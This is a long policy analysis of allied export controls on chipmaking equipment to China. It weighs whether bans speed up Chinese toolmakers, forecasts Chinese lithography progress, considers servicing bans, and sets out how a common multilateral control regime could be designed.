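A joint ban would cost the allies sales and expose them to Chinese retaliation. It would not be worth it if the main effect were to help Chinese toolmakers replace ASML and Tokyo Electron. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, raised a similar concern in October, telling reporters that keeping immersion scanners out "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. A ban could therefore both slow China's chipmaking and speed up its toolmaking, and its value depends on how large each effect is and when it arrives.

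### A protected market, or a plan that was coming anyway?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese plants normally buy ASML scanners when they can, because a worse machine wastes time and wafers. Chinese toolmakers then lack the customers who would give them the money and production experience to improve. A ban gives them those customers, and it also takes revenue from foreign toolmakers, who would have spent part of it on research. If all of this is right, the gap between Chinese and foreign machines closes faster with a ban.

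CSIS gave the fullest reply in 2024 to the argument that controls speed up China's toolmakers. Beijing called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in 2006, long before the current controls. In 2015 it set targets for toolmakers, including Chinese-made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021 alone. If China means to replace foreign machines whatever other countries do, selling to it won't hold back its toolmakers for long. In the meantime, the machines let Chinese plants make more chips and give Chinese engineers equipment to reverse-engineer.

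CSIS also found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 on and slightly more slowly after 2021, which does not look like a boom set off by export controls. China came to dominate solar cells even though the United States never restricted the equipment for making them, so Chinese competitors can emerge under open trade. Controls could still change how quickly they emerge, and solar equipment is much easier to build than chipmaking tools.

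Both sides could cite the memory maker YMTC as evidence. In 2019 more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full-time on replacing American technology, although no significant American controls applied to the company yet. They had started a year after Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, because YMTC feared the same treatment. When restrictions reached YMTC in 2022, about half of its equipment was still American. It is now moving towards plants built mostly with Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC wanted to replace American technology before it faced controls itself, but it seems to have done most of the replacing afterwards.

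Lithography fits the critics' account better. The state-backed company SMEE has been trying to make DUV scanners since 2002. It built a prototype dry ArF machine in 2011 but has sold hardly any. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a Chinese scanner in its plant. Two years later SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Beijing's plans explain why SMEE existed, but after twenty years it still had no serious customer. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* quotes Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre, who concludes that American controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

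### Strong in etching, weak in lithography

Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. The broker expects the share to reach 52% by 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

Another figure cited for 2025, 35%, is a share of machines installed. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports that Chinese machines made up 35% of the machines installed but about 23% of equipment sales by value. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is partly because Chinese firms sell few scanners, which are among the most expensive machines in a plant.

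Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025 at above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in measurement, and 18% in lithography, where most of the Chinese machines were for older chips or for packaging. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition machines to be good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though they may work more slowly and Chinese firms could not immediately replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines.

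McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004. Because a plant needs every type of machine, progress in etching cannot raise that limit much while Chinese scanners lag behind.

It is unclear how much of the rise is due to export controls. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms, which protects those firms' market regardless of US policy. Foreign machines have also been in short supply worldwide, and Chinese plants that stockpiled them in 2024 had less need for more. But Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese firms gained market share in 2025 in ion implanters, deposition, etching and cleaning, and lost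 some in assembly, testing and packaging equipment, which the controls mostly don't cover. This pattern is consistent with controls helping local toolmakers, but it is weak evidence because demand for packaging equipment may have grown faster outside China.

A protected market has not made these companies very profitable. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 14 to 49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* blames price wars at plants that foreign firms used to supply. Toolmakers that cut prices to win customers have less money for research, though the state can make up the difference.

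### Five scanners and a prototype

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the maker of China's immersion scanners as Aishengna, a state-owned company that has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025.

The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, not volume production. Nobody has published their speed or overlay accuracy. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. Aishengna imports many critical components from Japan, and late deliveries held its 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

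China's EUV machine is much further from production. Reuters found that a prototype finished in Shenzhen in early 2025 can generate EUV light but had produced no working chips. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and hired former ASML engineers, which supports the view that past sales helped China's toolmakers. Beijing wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

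Chinese EUV light sources are still much weaker than ASML's. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. The start-up Langdao Silex claims just over 15 watts, apparently measured at the plasma, before any light is lost at the mirrors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. A scanner also needs mirrors as good as Zeiss's and a stage that can move a wafer very fast and still place it within nanometres.

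### When could Chinese machines replace ASML's?

The most carefully explained forecast, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimates when chipmakers will use Chinese machines on a large scale, rather than when China will have a working machine. It covers immersion lithography for 7-nanometre chips and EUV for 5-nanometre chips.

Both of its methods assume that China will need as long as ASML and its partners did. The first method counts from the start of each industry. The first DUV machine for research appeared in 1988, and TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips made with immersion machines thirty years later, in 2018. Adding thirty years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second method counts from each side's first commercial scanner of an older DUV type. ASML's came in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's chips, and SMEE's came in 2011, which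 gives 2038.

The other method matches Chinese machines to older ASML ones and assumes China will progress at the same pace. The forecasters judge that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to ship the NXT:1980Di, which can print 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC needed eleven to sell such chips. At that pace, China would reach this stage with its own machines between 2033 and 2036. The Shenzhen EUV prototype corresponds to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came twelve to fourteen years before TSMC's 5-nanometre chips.

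| Forecast | Immersion lithography | EUV lithography | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from the start of the industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 | ASML's and TSMC's history |
| AI Futures Project, by matching machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 | ASML's history and reports on Chinese prototypes |
| UBS | 2028–2031 | Not before about 2036 | Largely Chinese patents |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | A public statement |

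The forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines, possibly for 28-nanometre chips. "Pre-commercial" could describe a machine that is more than a decade from commercial use or one that is nearly ready, since ASML's EUV machines were at that stage from 2006 to 2019.

The forecasters stress that the AI Futures dates are starting points, and the two methods are not independent checks because both are based on ASML's pace. China may go faster because it knows which approaches worked, can steal designs and hire people who have done the work before, has far more state money than ASML had, and can use AI for software and simulation. But ASML had Zeiss for optics and TSMC as a partner, while China's suppliers are weaker and its chipmakers less experienced. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for ArF machines even in China.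 On balance, immersion machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips seem more likely in the early 2030s than in the 2020s, with EUV machines some years later.

How much would a ban have to speed up Chinese toolmakers to defeat its own purpose? Suppose that without a ban China would import 90 immersion scanners a year, as it did in 2024, and that its own would be ready for mass use in five years. A ban stops the imports but makes the Chinese scanners ready in two years instead of five. China then has three years to make up for 450 lost machines:

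home output needed = imports a year × years until ready without a ban / years gained

This comes to 150 scanners a year, more than ASML ships worldwide. If Chinese plants have stockpiled so many that they would import only 30 a year, the figure falls to 50, well above the 20 that Aishengna plans for 2027. The Chinese machines would also have to be as good as ASML's.

So even if a ban on scanners greatly sped up China's toolmakers, China would still have fewer scanners for several years. Afterwards, its toolmakers would have three more years of experience and might start to sell abroad. The ban in effect trades fewer Chinese chips now for a stronger Chinese competitor later. For ordinary etching machines this is a bad trade, because Chinese ones are already good enough that a ban would deny China very little.

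### What happens when the maker's engineers leave?

Blocking new sales matters less if Chinese chipmakers already have the machines they need. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would also affect the 300 or more immersion scanners already in China.

Scanners need regular calibration, replacement parts, repairs and software updates. ChinaTalk reports that most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and that ASML and Tokyo Electron hired them locally, so they could do the same work for a new employer. Engineers come from abroad only for some specialised jobs. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, though RSLaser in Beijing might supply a substitute for Cymer's and Gigaphoton's lasers. Chinese plants already buy wafer stages, optical elements and sensors from independent suppliers,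 according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

The judgements in this table are rough, since nobody has tried to run a large fleet of immersion scanners without ASML.

| Task | Could Chinese plants do it without ASML? | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and routine upkeep | Probably, with ASML's former staff | Little at first |
| Replacing lasers and other worn parts | While stocks last, then partly | Original parts |
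| Repairing stages, sensors and optics | With difficulty | Parts of the original precision |
| Correcting overlay | Partly | ASML's newest software and its data from other plants |
| Updating software | No, but old versions would still run | New corrections and features |

Overlay would probably cause trouble first. A scanner that drifts by a nanometre may be useless for the repeated exposures of a 7-nanometre chip but still fine for a 28-nanometre one. Losing calibration would therefore affect the plants Washington most wants to stop before it affected others.

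Published estimates of how long the machines would last range from a year to much longer, and few have a stated basis. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the machines could be inoperable within a year, but its own writer doubts that the plants would halt. IO+ expects yields to worsen within 12 to 18 months but gives no source. McGuire told Congress that China probably could not keep its scanners running without ASML, but did not explain why. In 2024, Evertiq predicted that affected machines would be inoperable from 2025 if the Dutch ended support, which they did not do.

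The best-qualified source for an estimate is Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades in the industry. Graphien wrote in *Lithography* in 2024 that immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part, but that each one will eventually stop without parts. Plants can delay this by stockpiling parts or taking them from other scanners.

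The closest thing to a test is that American toolmakers have been unable to service machines at China's advanced plants since October 2022. The plants have kept running, though perhaps not smoothly. In early 2025 an accident during annual maintenance at SMIC reduced yields for more than a month, and problems with new machines reduced them further. SMIC expected these problems to cut second-quarter revenue by up to 6%. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* suggests that SMIC's engineers may have lacked the training for work that American firms are no longer allowed to do. SMIC did not give that explanation, and maintenance also goes wrong at plants elsewhere.

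Even a fairly effective servicing ban might take years to affect AI chip production. By the earlier calculation, twelve immersion scanners could print 1.6 million AI dies a year even on pessimistic assumptions, and China has roughly 343. If a fifth of those still working failed each year, the number would fall to twelve in about 15 years. If half failed each year, it would take about five. Beijing could reserve the best machines, parts and engineers for advanced plants and let the others run down, so a ban meant for AI chips might hurt car chip production first. The main reason to doubt this is overlay, because twelve working scanners can't make AI chips if none of them aligns the chip's layers accurately enough.

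A servicing ban could also give ASML's knowledge to a competitor. The lithography veteran @lithos_graphein told Hindustan Times that the scanners would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data. According to anonymous sources cited by TrendForce, Chinese engineers have already damaged a DUV machine while trying to copy it and had to ask ASML for help. Copying appears to be hard, but a plant that has already lost ASML's support has less to lose by trying.

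### Would foreign toolmakers run short of research money?

CSIS answers the worry about research money by pointing out that demand for chipmaking machines follows global demand for chips. If China cannot make an advanced chip, a plant in Taiwan or the United States will make it and need much the same equipment. Dassen told investors in 2024 that ASML models worldwide demand for wafers, regardless of which country they come from.

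That reply works well for EUV machines and the most advanced etching and deposition equipment, but badly when a Chinese toolmaker takes the order. If Naura sells a Chinese plant the etching machine that Lam is barred from selling, the plant stays in China and no plant elsewhere needs to buy a machine in its place.

ASML currently looks able to absorb the loss from a full servicing ban. Dassen expects such a ban to cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%, which would shrink its research budget by the same percentage if it always spent the same share of revenue on research. But ASML expects its sales to grow by more than a third in 2026, so the budget would still be larger than in 2025. The loss would be much harder to absorb if demand for AI chips fell.

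Foreign toolmakers' revenue from China is also likely to shrink without new controls. Goldman Sachs expects China's spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. Combined with Bernstein's forecast for local suppliers, this implies that foreign toolmakers' sales in China would fall from about $32 billion to $29 billion while the market grows by more than a third. Controls would bring forward a loss that is partly coming anyway, though sales in the intervening years are worth tens of billions of dollars.

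### Cars, appliances and memory

Most of the machines that the MATCH Act would cover make ordinary chips. China produces most of the world's 28-nanometre chips and would struggle to add capacity without new DUV machines, so supplies for carmakers and electronics firms would tighten. Older memory chips need the same machines, and the industry has been counting on new Chinese plants to bring down soaring memory prices. TNW's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment* reports that China's commerce ministry warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" global supply chains. The risk is real, though the ministry has an obvious interest in warning of it.

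McGuire regards slower growth in Chinese output of ordinary chips as a benefit. China made 34% of the world's chips of 28 nanometres and older in 2023, and one projection puts its share at 47% in 2027. A country that depends on China for these chips is open to the kind of pressure that carmakers felt over Nexperia. McGuire would therefore ban sales of all equipment for 300-millimetre wafers, a ban that would cover most chips of 90 nanometres and below.

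The shortage would come before the independence. CSIS notes that chipmakers outside China have avoided investing in ordinary chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity. A ban would remove some of that fear, but new plants take years to build.

A Chinese scanner could also find its first real customers among makers of ordinary chips. Aishengna's machine can reportedly pattern 28-nanometre chips without repeated exposures. If ASML is barred from selling scanners to the plants that make these chips, Aishengna gains buyers whose needs it might soon meet, and the production experience that SMEE never had. An EUV ban helps Chinese rivals much less, because no Chinese company has an EUV machine to sell.

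Graphien has suggested a less drastic way to limit advanced production. ASML could use a software update to reduce the overlay accuracy of its better scanners in China to about 2.5 nanometres. They could still make ordinary chips. Chinese engineers would surely try to reverse the change, and nobody has shown how well ASML could stop them.

### Controls with an expiry date

A country that makes a machine has leverage over buyers only while they would be much worse off without the machine. That leverage shrinks as Chinese machines improve and new Chinese factories open. Chinese toolmakers improve even without export controls, and controls probably speed them up. Governments that want joint controls therefore lose leverage with every year they spend negotiating. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* points out that Europe's hold over immersion scanners may end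 well before China can make EUV machines.

EUV machines and their parts are the clearest case for joint control, because China probably cannot replace them before the late 2030s. Immersion scanners come next. China is perhaps two to ten years from replacing them, depending on which forecast is right and which chips a plant makes. The best inspection machines are probably worth including too, since Chinese firms supply only a quarter of the market for measuring equipment. Ordinary etching, deposition and cleaning machines are not worth including, because a ban would mostly move orders to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC.

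Components deserve more attention, because a ban on finished machines gives Chinese toolmakers customers, while a ban on components makes it harder for them to serve those customers. McGuire notes that allied firms are still allowed to sell most components to Chinese toolmakers, and that Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers. A component ban would also create a protected market for Chinese makers of lasers, lenses and valves, but they would have to catch up before Aishengna could build many scanners without imported parts. Japan may therefore have much of the power to delay China's immersion scanners, since its firms supply those parts today.

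## What would a working common regime consist of?

If Japan stopped selling scanner parts to Aishengna, the maker of China's first immersion machines, the company would look for substitutes in Germany, the United States and elsewhere. For the cutoff to work, those governments would have to refuse to sell the same parts at about the same time, and keep refusing for years. A common regime consists of the rules and habits that would make this likely. It has to close the gaps between countries' control lists, licensing, timing and enforcement, and give each government a reason to stay in the regime.

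### One list, including parts and repairs

When control lists differ, a buyer can get a machine from a country that leaves it off its list. A shared list should define machines by what they can do, such as how accurately a scanner aligns one layer with another, because a list of model names would need updating whenever a toolmaker released a new model. Governments also have to agree on how to calculate the thresholds, since the Dutch and Wassenaar lists use the same 45-nanometre limit but cover different scanners.

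A shared list would need little new law, because every producing country can already add machines to its own control list. But if the Netherlands added a machine to its list, other EU members would have to do the same or put the machine on the common EU list. Toolmakers whose products fall just inside a control threshold would resist, and their governments would probably try to move the threshold.

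Parts and repairs need the same controls as machines, or ASML and Tokyo Electron will keep maintaining plants that Lam may not service. This requires a larger legal change than controlling machines, because the allies would have to extend their weapons rules to cover help with advanced chips, as the United States did, or pass new laws. The EU would also have to narrow its exemption for the knowledge needed to repair lawfully exported machines. South Korea and Taiwan have laws against transferring industrial technology, but the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) points out that these do not apply to direct sales of goods or software. ASML would resist a servicing ban most, and Japanese component makers would resist losing Aishengna as a customer.

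Members could treat their firms equally without a total ban by all licensing the same basic repairs, on condition that the engineers report what the plant is making. This would deny China less than if every member adopted the present American rule. But no firm would win business because a competitor had to stay out, and governments would still get some information from inside the plants.

### The same answer from every government

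A shared list achieves little if one government approves what another refuses. The EU can make its members require a licence, but CSIS (2025) notes that each government may then approve every application it receives. Members of a common regime would therefore have to agree on what to refuse. They could refuse all applications for EUV machines. For machines that also make ordinary chips, officials in every member country could ask who owns the plant, what it makes, and whether it is next to a restricted one.

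European governments object to a presumption of denial that names China. The members could instead agree to refuse licences for plants outside an approved group of countries if those plants make chips with features below a certain size. Officials would still assess each application, and the result for China would be much the same. Blocking sales of unlisted machines to a named company would be harder for EU states, which would have to agree on sanctions unanimously.

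Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors*, a set of scenarios for 2029, includes a more drastic change, in which a new EU body makes the final decisions on chip technology exports to China. This could stop EU members from undercutting each other, but national governments would have to give up their licensing powers. Coordination with outside partners could also be slow, because in the scenario the EU must first agree internally.

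A rule against undercutting would cover sales that the common policy did not foresee. A member that refused a sale would tell the others within days, and for the next few years they would have to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. In the Emcore case, the rule would have obliged Germany to talk to the United States before Aixtron made its sale.

The rule would not have helped ETEC, which lost its order to a Swedish firm while American officials were still considering the licence. When two toolmakers applied to supply SMIC, American officials left far more applications undecided than they refused. If the rule covered only refusals, other members would have been free to make the sales left undecided. Members should therefore also report applications that raise serious concerns, even before deciding them.

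CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* describes forms of cooperation ranging from quarterly general talks to a CoCom-like system in which members review and veto one another's exports. A no-undercutting rule falls between these and is probably easier to accept than a veto. Governments might still need new legal authority to share details of confidential orders. Companies would fear that those details could reach competitors, and an ally might suspect that a refusal was meant to help the refusing country's own firms. Requiring written reasons and an expiry date for each refusal would make such abuse easier to spot.

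### Starting together and keeping up

In June and July 2023, shortly before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. CSIS takes these figures from a Financial Times analysis, which found that most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

If all members started a control on the same date, Chinese plants could not get around one country's control by buying from another that had yet to act. They could still rush to buy before that date if they had warning, and Japan and the Netherlands both gave about two months' notice of their controls. Members could prevent such a rush by requiring licences from the day they announced a control and settling the details afterwards, though some would need emergency powers to do so. Exporters would object because they could be left with finished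 machines they were not allowed to ship.

The list also has to keep up with the technology. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years even under favourable circumstances, according to CSIS, and the chance to do so usually comes once a year. A small group could meet every few months, and many of its members could then change their national lists by ministerial order. Voting is the harder problem, because requiring unanimity would let any member block an update, while majority voting might force the Dutch to ban exports of an ASML machine. One compromise would let a majority control a new item for six months, after which the control would lapse unless every member agreed to keep it.

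### Knowing where the machines are

Buyers will look for the country that checks least. In their proposal for a new export control regime, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) would therefore make better-funded enforcement a condition of membership. They say the United States has significantly more licensing and enforcement resources per head than its allies, though it too needs more. A minimum standard could cover inspections and fines, and make it an offence to move a machine without permission, even after delivery. This would require parliaments to raise some penalties and finance ministries to pay for inspectors.

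A common regime could borrow a tracking scheme from research on governing AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each leading AI chip a unique identity and recording every change of owner. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the last recorded owner would be responsible for any that disappeared. Tracking lithography scanners this way would be much easier, because Chinese-owned plants have imported only about 343 immersion machines, while an AI company may own many thousands of chips.

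If Chinese plants had moved 10 of those 343 scanners without permission, inspectors who checked 70 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the plants had moved only one, the chance would be about 20%. Random visits would therefore probably detect a widespread practice but miss a single move. China could also refuse the visits, in which case members could make future parts and repairs conditional on access.

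Enforcement also relies on companies and their employees. Employees who regard controls as legitimate may report violations, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress.

### Staying in the regime, and leaving it

A member that loses large sales, or faces Chinese retaliation alone, may stop enforcing the rules without formally leaving. The group could agree in advance on what each member would do if China cut off supplies to one of them, such as sharing stocks of car chips or restricting a particular Chinese import. Governments that expect to escape retaliation have the least reason to make such promises, which also need money from parliaments and, in Europe, often the consent of other EU members.

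Trade terms may be easier to offer than cash. According to Just Security, the American trade agreement with Taiwan gives Taiwan better terms and market access, and Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. South Korea or Japan might accept a similar exchange, though American industries that compete with their exports would resist it.

Backsliding is hard to prevent by treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared control list for AI chips and finds that it is hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Frequent reports on licences would at least shorten the time in which a country can benefit from cheating. In the earlier two-country example, with a security benefit of 5 and discovery after a year, a government had to value next year's gains at least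 0.67 times as much as this year's to keep its promise. If quarterly reports revealed the cheating after three months, that threshold would fall to 0.2.

Members also need a penalty that they would be willing to use. Wolf and Weinstein propose exempting participating countries from most American extraterritorial rules, so a country that weakened its controls could lose that exemption. The United States faces no comparable penalty, and it allowed sales of H200 chips to China while asking the Dutch to give up sales of scanners. A fair rule would release the other members from any obligation that the United States had stopped observing. Congress would probably dislike this rule, but without it the allies could reasonably suspect that the regime bound only them.

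Finally, each control needs a test for ending it once China can make the machine itself. The 75% test in the Senate's version of the MATCH Act would probably end controls on ordinary etching tools too late. An expiry date would require those who want to keep a control to justify it, and many American lawmakers would resist it for that reason.

### Which proposal comes closest?

The U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), or STRIDE Act, would instruct the State Department to seek a common policy with the other producing countries. Its sponsors introduced it in November 2025, and according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*, a House committee amended it and approved it 44 to 0. The table describes the bill as introduced, Just Security's proposed new CoCom, the American licence exemptions that began in 2024, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

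| Requirement | STRIDE Act | New CoCom | Licence exemptions | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list | An aim, including chipmaking materials | Yes, starting with equipment | Yes, item by item | AI chips and the most advanced equipment |
| Parts and servicing | An aim for both | Other inputs later; nothing specific on servicing | Listed items only | Nothing specific on servicing |
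| Common licensing policy | An aim, without details | Yes | No | Yes, based on AI safeguards |
| No undercutting | An aim | No specific rule | No | Members all refuse countries without safeguards |
| Enforcement and data on buyers | Joint monitoring and shared data | Equivalent standards | No | Chip registry and audits |
| Shared costs | No | Trade benefits | Less paperwork | Access to chips |
| Answer to backsliding | American rules may extend to the ally | The MATCH Act | Loss of the exemption | Loss of access to chips |
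| Path to loosening | No | No | No | Yes, after verified assurances |

None of the four sets a common start date. The STRIDE Act matches the list of requirements best, but it binds American officials, not allies. In the original version, if the State Department found an ally's measures insufficient, it would ask a review board to meet, and the board would have to agree on a plan within 21 days. The department would recommend how to apply the foreign direct product rule to the ally's products and which of the ally's companies to put on the Entity List. The STRIDE Act is not among the three bills that Eastland lists for the defence package, so Congress may enact the MATCH Act's deadline without the STRIDE Act's plan for lasting coordination.

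The new CoCom proposed in Just Security would have six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group is small, but its members make nearly all the important equipment. A formal body could give some governments authority they lack, since Casey notes that some countries' laws allow only controls that are part of an international effort. Casey also reports that sceptics expect a new institution to add little to informal arrangements such as the understanding of January 2023, but that understanding left gaps in servicing and in controls on named buyers.

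Wolf and Weinstein would require each member to have legal powers to restrict exports to particular countries, buyers and uses. They thought the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved that allies could change their laws, but warned that trying to do everything at once would probably fail. They proposed starting with a written record of the Russia controls and a common rule on military buyers in countries under arms embargoes. They seem to have been too optimistic about the EU, which used sanctions against Russia and three years later still had no ordinary power to restrict exports to named buyers.

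American licence exemptions require the least new law, but BIS would have to base them on a country's licensing record and its reports of refused sales as well as its control list. BIS would also have to offer more than reduced paperwork. Wolf and Weinstein's broader exemption from American extraterritorial rules would be a better reward.

Rogowsky wants the G7 to form a "Tech Control Alliance" with common control lists, shared licence data and joint efforts to persuade other countries. The G7 includes the United States, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands, so it would have to invite the Netherlands, which matters most for lithography. The G7 is better suited to answering Chinese retaliation, because its members are large markets.

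The Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a different purpose. It would let countries import large numbers of leading AI chips only if they followed internationally agreed safeguards on advanced AI. The threat of losing access works because chips become outdated within a few years and companies have to keep buying new ones. A scanner lasts for decades, so denying its owner the next model hurts much less. For machines, the closest equivalent to cutting off new chips is cutting off parts and repairs.

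*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chipmaking equipment to non-members, and a central body would have to authorise and track even sales between members. Equipment matters for such plans because, as Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, governments can track new AI chips more easily while a few plants and suppliers make nearly all of them. If a ban led China to build a complete supply chain of its own, tracking would become harder. For people whose main concern is dangerous AI, this is a reason to offer China renewed access to foreign machines in return for inspections.

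### How many governments are enough?

The smallest group of countries that can deny China a product depends on who makes comparable machines, whether China makes them too, and how easily traders can resell them.

| Product | Governments that would have to refuse | What China could still get |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | The Netherlands | No comparable machine until its own are ready |
| Etching machines | The United States and Japan, probably with South Korea as a precaution | Machines from NAURA and AMEC |
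| Five-axis machine tools | Japan, Germany, the United States, South Korea, Switzerland, Italy and Taiwan, plus help from trading hubs | Chinese machines and some smuggled foreign ones |

The Netherlands can block exports of EUV machines on its own. The United States and Germany could also block production by withholding light sources or optics, but then no customer would get the machines. Germany currently has no licensing power over optics shipped to ASML, but CSIS notes that the EU has a list of highly sensitive items that need a licence even when shipped between member states. Adding the optics to that list would give Germany this power. Members other than the Netherlands would mainly help if a future Dutch government stopped blocking exports, or if China tried to buy the parts for a machine of its own.

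American and Japanese firms make most of the etching machines sold outside China, so those two governments could stop most foreign supply, but not the Chinese firms that already supply more than 40% of their home market in etching. Suppose a joint ban removed the other 60%. The earlier formula for imperfect substitutes, with β close to 1, implies that China would keep about 40% of its output if Chinese and foreign machines were poor substitutes (σ = 2), and about 80% if they were close substitutes (σ = 5). The formula ignores limits on how fast NAURA can expand, so China's output would be lower than these estimates in the first year. For the finest features, where Chinese tools are weakest, a ban by the two governments may still be enough.

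Controlling machine tools would require a much larger group of governments. Belfield reports that each dual-use product overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Even if all seven governments in the table refused to sell, traders in other countries could resell lathes and milling machines. The group would therefore need help from places such as Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which would have to watch their ports but would not have to give up any production. Japan and Germany could instead try to withhold only the best numerical controllers. This would involve fewer governments, but controllers are even easier to smuggle than the machines they run.

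### Small and strict, or large and loose?

A small group can agree on stricter rules, but it leaves more suppliers outside. In a simple example, a buyer wants 100 machines. Outsiders normally supply a share u of them and can expand by half. A strict group lets through a share s of its own machines, while a large group with no outsiders lets through a share l. The strict group denies the buyer more if

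u < (l − s) / (1.5 − s)

If the small, strict group lets through 5% and the large one 30%, the small group does better as long as outsiders supply less than about 17%. If outsiders supply 10%, the buyer gets 19 or 20 machines from the small group and its outsiders combined, compared with 30 from the large group. If outsiders supply 30%, the buyer gets 48 or 49, so the large group does better.

The leak rates are invented, but the result suggests using different groups for different products. The Netherlands and Japan make almost all lithography equipment, so weakening the rules to attract more members would gain little. For machine tools, a strict agreement between only two or three countries would mostly shift orders to other producing countries. A wider group that only shared licence refusals and watched for resales would probably achieve more.

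The allies face the same choice over how many products to control. A broad list makes it harder for a plant to disguise what it makes, and it covers the older chips that go into weapons, but it costs them far more sales.

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the satellite controls in 1998, presents those controls as a warning against the MATCH Act. The comparison is fair for ordinary valves and sensors, which have other suppliers, but much weaker for EUV light sources.

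There is also some evidence that the narrowest control, withholding EUV machines from China, already works. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. If he is right, this control is limiting how advanced Chinese chips can become, while a ban on immersion scanners would mainly limit how many China can make, and only after several years.

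A broad list can deny China less than a narrow one. If adding ordinary etching machines led Japan to stay out, the group would gain nothing on etching, because Tokyo Electron would keep selling them, and it would lose Japan's help with tracks, immersion scanners and the parts that Aishengna imports. The members should therefore add a product only if they can deny it to China and no government they need would leave because of it. That test limits the list to lithography, its main components and perhaps the best inspection machines, which is also the list that China's progress in toolmaking supports. Governments that chose it would have to accept that China could still make most of the older chips used in missiles and radars.
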